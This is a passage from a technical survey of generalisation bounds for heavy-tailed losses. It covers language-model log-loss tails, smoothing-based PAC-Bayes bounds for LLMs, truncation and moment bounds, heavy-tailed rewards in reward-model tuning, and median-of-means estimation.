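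*When Mean CE Fails* (2026) argues that a small share of high-loss tokens can dominate a model's mean cross-entropy, and recommends also reporting the median and 95th percentile. These are useful summaries of typical behaviour, but neither depends on how large the top 5% of losses are.

Predicted probabilities offer indirect evidence. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) ranked the next-token probabilities of Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia articles. Among the top 12,825 tokens, a tenth of the vocabulary, the probability of the r-th most likely token was roughly proportional to r^(−1.8).

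If this pattern continued forever and the next token followed the model's probabilities, the mean of exp(λℓ) would be the sum of p^(1−λ) over all tokens. This sum is finite only when 1.8(1 − λ) is above 1, which means λ is below about 0.44, so the log-loss would be sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian.

With a finite vocabulary, the loss need not follow a power law. If a model samples a token from its own probabilities, with loss ℓ = −log p, the mean of exp(ℓ) is the sum of p × (1/p), which is at most the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 128,000 here. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a loss above 25 is then at most two in a million.

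This guarantee doesn't hold for text written by people. If a token occurs once in a million times in some context and the model gives it a probability of e^(−100), that token alone adds about 10³⁷ to the mean of exp(ℓ). The upper tail therefore depends on how badly the model underestimates rare continuations, which can't be determined from the model's own probabilities.

The tail of the loss is easy to confuse with the tail of error severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) measures error severity in open-weight language models and finds that stretched-exponential and lognormal curves usually fit it best. It also finds 85 pairs of models with matched accuracy but clearly different severity distributions. Because severity ratings are not log-losses, these fits don't show that the log-loss lacks a moment-generating function.

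Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a few training examples and the gradient on all of them. Its tail affects how training moves through the parameters, but it can be very different from the tail of the loss. For example, in linear regression with all weights at zero, the squared error is y² and the gradient is −2xy, so if the labels are bounded and the inputs are heavy-tailed, the loss is bounded but the gradient noise is heavy-tailed.

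## What can be proved when the loss is not sub-exponential?

If an analyst cannot prove a tail condition, they can change the loss, assume less about its tail, or replace the average with another estimate. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) changed the loss. They saw no tail condition they could justify for a language model's log-loss, so they altered the model's predictions to give the loss an upper bound.

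### Capping the log-loss

The simplest way to cap the loss is clipping, which raises every predicted probability below some floor to that floor. With a floor of one in 500,000, the log-loss can't exceed the natural log of 500,000, or about 13.1 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). But the clipped probabilities can add up to more than 1, so they may no longer form a probability distribution.

Prediction smoothing avoids this by mixing the model's probability p for each token with a uniform distribution over all V tokens:

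p̃ = (1 − α)p + α/V

No token then has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most log(V/α). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a mixing weight α of 0.1, this bound is again log 500,000, or 13.1 nats. The smallest possible loss is about 0.1, so all losses lie in an interval of length 13.0. For a model fixed in advance and 10,000 fresh, independent texts, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.01 is 0.20 nats per token.

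Smoothing with α = 0.1 never raises the loss on a token by more than −log(0.9), or 0.105 nats, but it can lower the loss by much more. If the model gave the correct token a probability of e^(−100), the loss drops from 100 to 13.1. The smoothed model can therefore have a much lower risk than the original. A bound on the smoothed model's risk does not limit the original's rare large losses, so the guarantee is useful only if the smoothed model is the one being used.

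### Bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues use a union bound with unequal shares of δ to cover a trained model. A model that compresses to a short file gets a large share, and log(1/π(θ)) is roughly the file's length in bits times log 2. They treat whole documents as the data points because tokens in the same document are not independent.

For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, this gave a bound of 70.76 bits per token, which is useless because uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62. Training a version with far fewer free parameters reduced the bound to 12.12. However, that version had a loss of 10.53 on validation text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and often produced ungrammatical text.

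Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, made each token a data point by conditioning on the text before it. They also let the model choose a separate mixing weight for each token. With so many more data points, rounding the weights of an existing model was enough compression:

| Model | Data points | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
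|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, few free parameters | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small, rounded weights | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The LLaMA2 bounds use a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The largest of the three models has the worst bound because of its file size. At 2 bits per weight, its 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bits. With α = 0.1, the margin would be about 3.6 bits, compared with 1.2 bits for a model with 7 billion weights.

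Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, much simpler models that predict each token from the last few tokens by counting. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, weaker than the 7.6 bits for GPT-2 Small. But like any bound that conditions on the preceding text, the token-level guarantee covers only the contexts in the sample.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduced the cost of the ceiling by using the observed variation of the loss. Let c be the model's compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Their bound on the risk of the smoothed, compressed model exceeds the original model's training loss by

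c·log V + Σ√c + √(2c) + the loss added by compression

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, c is about 1/9. The four terms are then 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats on top of a training loss of about 2. Uniform guessing costs 10.8. They also evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of language models, where the first and third terms contributed most and did not shrink as the models grew.

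The third term is the price of smoothing. Finzi and colleagues call it pessimistic and suggest that a different approach might improve it, but a more exact calculation is enough. Smoothing adds at most −log(1 − α) to the training loss and c·log(1/α) to the first term. The best α is c/(1 + c), which is 0.1 in the example, and the sum is then

(1 + c)·log(1 + c) − c·log c

At c = 1/9 this is 0.36 instead of 0.47, and at c = 0.001 it is 0.008 instead of 0.045. The square-root term Σ√c remains, and the fitted Σ levels off at about 0.27 for large models.

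A February 2026 paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, still relies on smoothing. It freezes GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, evaluates them on held-out text, and obtains bounds better than uniform guessing from about 50,000 samples. It acknowledges that Hoeffding's bound would be tighter for a frozen model. The paper's margin contains a count of active internal features, around 10,000, where Hoeffding's contains log(1/δ), which is 4.6 at δ = 0.01. This makes the paper's margin at least 47 times as large. The feature count is included to relate generalisation to the model's internal representations.

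### Truncation and finite moments

Truncation leaves the model alone and caps the loss only inside the proof. Write m_p for an upper limit on E[ℓ^p] that holds for every parameter setting. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, refine a method from Alquier's doctoral thesis:

1. Choose a threshold T. Split each loss into a main part, which is ℓ if ℓ ≤ T and zero otherwise, and a remainder.
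2. The main part lies between 0 and T, so a bound for bounded losses applies. Theirs limits its risk to a·L̂_T + γTK/n, where L̂_T is the empirical risk of the main part, γ is a number above 1, and a = γ·log(γ/(γ − 1)). Here K is the KL divergence plus log(1/δ) and a term of about ½ log n.
3. If ℓ is above T, then ℓ is at most ℓ^p/T^(p−1). The remainder therefore has a mean of at most m_p/T^(p−1).
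4. Raising T increases the cost of the main part and reduces the remainder. With T = (m_p·n)^(1/p), both costs shrink like n^(−(p−1)/p).

The rate is 1/√n if only the second moment is finite, n^(−2/3) with three finite moments, and n^(−0.9) with ten. It approaches 1/n as the number of finite moments, p, grows and the loss becomes effectively bounded. These rates apply only to the terms added to a·L̂_T, where a is always above 1 (1.39 for γ = 2 and 1.05 for γ = 10). Bringing a closer to 1 requires a larger γ, which brings back the 1/√n rate unless the empirical risk is close to zero.

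Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the limit in step 3 with an extra factor of 1/(p − 1), because they omit the term T·P(ℓ > T) when they compute the mean of the remainder. The factor makes no difference for p = 2 but is wrong for larger p. For a loss that always equals 1.1, with T = 1 and p = 3, their limit is 0.67, but the true mean is 1.1. Removing the factor corrects the bound without changing its rate.

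A bound with a faster rate can also be larger when the sample is small. For the one-in-100,000 landslide with a loss of one million, m₂ is about 10⁷ and m₃ about 10¹³. With 1,000 journeys, the factor m_p^(1/p)·n^(−(p−1)/p) is 100 for p = 2 and 215 for p = 3. With a million journeys, it is 3.2 for p = 2 and 2.2 for p = 3. The third moment gives the smaller factor only above 100,000 journeys, where the expected number of landslides in the sample exceeds one.

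The same method covers sub-Weibull losses with any tail parameter q, because all their moments are finite and m_p^(1/p) grows no faster than p^q. Taking p = log n gives a rate of (log n)^q/n, again added to a multiple of the empirical risk.

If the threshold also adapts to the KL divergence, the bound depends on δ through log(1/δ) to the power (p − 1)/p. Some earlier moment bounds contain 1/δ itself, which is 100 at δ = 0.01, while log(1/δ) is 4.6. The bound also applies to ordinary training, because replacing the truncated empirical risk with the ordinary one never lowers the bound. Its weakness is that m_p must be assumed, as E[ℓ²] was in the one-sided bound.

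### A separate range for each parameter setting

If the data are bounded, each parameter setting has its own largest loss, even when no ceiling covers them all. Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Unleashed*, call this a hypothesis-dependent range. Let C(θ) be the ceiling for θ, and fix a number t before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior-averaged gap is at most

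( KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ) + log E_π[exp(t²C(θ)²/(2n))] ) / t

The 2 in the exponent can be replaced by an 8. Haddouche and colleagues apply Hoeffding's lemma to an interval from −C(θ) to C(θ), but the loss lies between 0 and C(θ), so an interval half as long is enough. They also require the prior and posterior to have the same support, but the change of measure does not need this.

This approach needs no tail constants, but the prior average can be large. For example, in a linear two-class classifier with log-loss and inputs of length at most 1, the losses of a weight vector w lie in an interval of length ‖w‖. Suppose there are 10,000 weights, a standard normal prior, a million data points, a KL divergence of 100 and δ = 0.01. The natural choice t = √n = 1,000 then gives a bound of 1.54, almost all from the prior average, while t = 290 gives 0.73.

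When the KL divergence is fixed, choosing t in proportion to √(n/d), where d is the number of weights, makes the bound grow like √d. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* reports a square-root dependence for its version of the term, an improvement on the earlier work.

For squared error, C(θ) grows like ‖w‖² and the exponent contains ‖w‖⁴, so the average under a normal prior is infinite for every t, even for a linear model. A bounded prior, or a bound that averages the proxy over the posterior, avoids this. Lotfi and colleagues rejected the method for language models because the ceiling grows exponentially with the number of layers in a deep network.

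### Infinite variance

The second-moment bound fails if the variance is infinite, as it is for squared error with Student-t noise and 3 degrees of freedom. A non-negative loss still has a one-sided bound if E[ℓ^p] is finite for some p between 1 and 2. Maurer's argument needs only one change:

1. For x ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p. The two sides are equal at zero, and the right-hand side has the larger derivative because 1 − exp(−x) ≤ x^(p−1).
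2. Put x = λℓ and take the mean, as before. The result is J(λ) ≤ λ^p·E[ℓ^p]/p.
3. Choosing the best λ in the Chernoff bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(θ) − L̂(θ) ≤ E[ℓ^p]^(1/p) · ( (p/(p − 1))·log(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p)

For p = 2, this is the same as the second-moment margin. As p falls towards 1, the margin shrinks more slowly as n grows, but it also depends less on δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 multiplies the margin by 1.73 for p = 2 and by 1.37 for p = 1.4.

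The Student-t example has a risk of 3, and its p-th moment is finite for p below 1.5. With p = 1.4 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.7 at n = 10,000 and still 0.45 at n = 1,000,000.

Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, credit the bound for averages to Aminian and extend it to other functions of independent data points. McDiarmid's classical inequality requires a limit on how much changing one data point can change the function f. Their October 2026 version asks only how much f could increase if one data point changed. Call that possible increase D_k for the k-th point, and let W be the largest value, over all settings of the other points, of the sum of the means of D_k^p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

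f − E[f] ≤ W^(1/p) · ( (p/(p − 1))·log(1/δ) )^((p−1)/p)

If f is minus the empirical risk, D_k is at most ℓ(θ, z_k)/n and the previous bound follows. The proof expresses the centred CGF of f as a KL divergence between the data distribution and a reweighted version of it, then bounds that divergence one data point at a time.

The extension matters for training because f can be the largest gap over a class of models. Eshima and colleagues use it to bound the risk of every model in an infinite class at once. The bound includes the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how closely the models' losses can match random signs. Here D_k is at most 1/n times the largest loss of any model in the class on the k-th point, so it is enough for that largest loss to have a finite p-th moment. This is a much stronger requirement than a finite p-th moment for each model's loss separately.

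### Heavy-tailed rewards

The upper tail matters for quantities that training tries to increase, such as rewards. After pretraining, developers often tune a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A limit on the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original is supposed to keep the two close.

With heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the KL divergence from the original model does not control the average reward. Suppose the original model's answers have a reward above x with probability exp(−√x), which is a sub-Weibull tail with q = 2. Let the tuned model give a small probability ε to answers with rewards above x and otherwise behave like the original. The KL divergence is then at most ε√x, while the average reward rises by about εx. If ε√x is fixed at 0.1, the gain is 0.1·√x, which grows without limit as x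 increases. With an exponential tail, exp(−x), the bound on the KL divergence is εx, so fixing it at 0.1 keeps the gain at around 0.1.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure for mutual information. An algorithm receives n independent values with the tail exp(−√x). With probability 1/log n it picks the largest, and otherwise it picks one at random. Between n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the mutual information rises only from 0.59 to 0.74, but the average excess of the chosen value over the mean rises from 8 to 15. As n increases further, this excess grows without limit even though the mutual information stays bounded.

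They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(P, Q) = log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1)

where α is no longer the mixing weight. It penalises large probability ratios more heavily. If the centred reward has tail parameter q and scale B, the average reward can rise by at most

B·( 2^q·(D_α + constant)^q + 2 )

This bound rules out unlimited reward inflation, but it is above 2B even if tuning changes nothing. It applies to an average, so it contains no δ. In a small simulated example with q = 2, the quantity they bounded fell from 0.18 to 0.009 as the selection became more random, while their best bound stayed at about 71.

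It is unclear whether reward models need such bounds. Zhang and colleagues note that common open-source reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they created heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments.

### Median-of-means

All the bounds on the risk so far use the empirical risk or a truncated version of it. A robust estimator can limit errors in both directions when the variance V is finite, with only a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. The median-of-means estimator divides the sample into k equal blocks, averages the losses in each, and takes the median of the k averages.

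By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2√(Vk/n) of the true risk with probability at least ¾. The median can be further away than this only if at least half of the block averages are, and by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−k/8). Setting k = 8·log(1/δ) therefore puts the median within √(32V·log(1/δ)/n) of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, before rounding k to a whole number.

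A loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a variance of 0.75. With 1,000 points and δ = 10⁻⁶, the margin is about 0.58, whereas Chebyshev's inequality gives the ordinary average a margin of 27. At δ = 0.01, the ordinary average has the smaller margin, 0.27 compared with 0.33.

This guarantee bounds the gap between the median of the block averages and the true risk. It does not cover ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, because that average can be far from the median. An analyst could minimise the median-of-means instead, but this might select a different network.

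Suppose a landslide occurs on one journey in 100,000. Network A has a loss of one million in a landslide and 6 on every other journey, so its risk is 16, while network B always has a loss of 10. A sample of a million journeys contains about ten landslides, and the sample mean is correctly lower for B in about 97% of samples. If the median-of-means is used with 37 blocks, ten landslides affect at most ten of them, so the median for A is 6. An analyst who compares medians therefore picks A, the worse network, in more than 99% of samples. The bound still holds, because its margin here is about 38 and the error is only 10. Eshima and colleagues also prove that the median-of-means stays close to its own expectation, but for A that expectation is about 6, well below the risk of 16.

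*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) applies truncation and median-of-means to the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. Assuming the loss has a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2, it obtains the rate n^(−(p−1)/p) and proves a matching lower bound, so no method can improve the rate under that assumption. One theorem bounds how far the untruncated estimate can exceed the true value, with a log(1/δ) dependence. This can't hold for very small δ, because the probability that a single enormous loss raises the estimate falls only polynomially.

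### What each method assumes

The rates below treat the KL divergence or compressed size as fixed.

| Method | Assumption | Rate | Dependence on δ | Constants the data do not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed log-loss | None on the tail, but the bound covers only the smoothed model | 1/√n | √log(1/δ) | None |
| Truncation | Finite p-th moment, p ≥ 2 | n^(−(p−1)/p), added to a multiple of the empirical risk | log(1/δ)^((p−1)/p) | m_p for every θ |
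| Range for each θ | Ceiling C(θ), finite prior average | 1/√n | log(1/δ) for fixed t | Limits on the data, if not known by design |
| One-sided moment bound | Non-negative loss, finite p-th moment, 1 < p ≤ 2 | n^(−(p−1)/p) | log(1/δ)^((p−1)/p) | E[ℓ^p] |
| Rényi bound on rewards | Sub-Weibull rewards | No sample size; grows like D_α^q | None, bounds an average | q and the scale B |
| Median-of-means | Finite variance | 1/√n, in both directions | √log(1/δ) | V |
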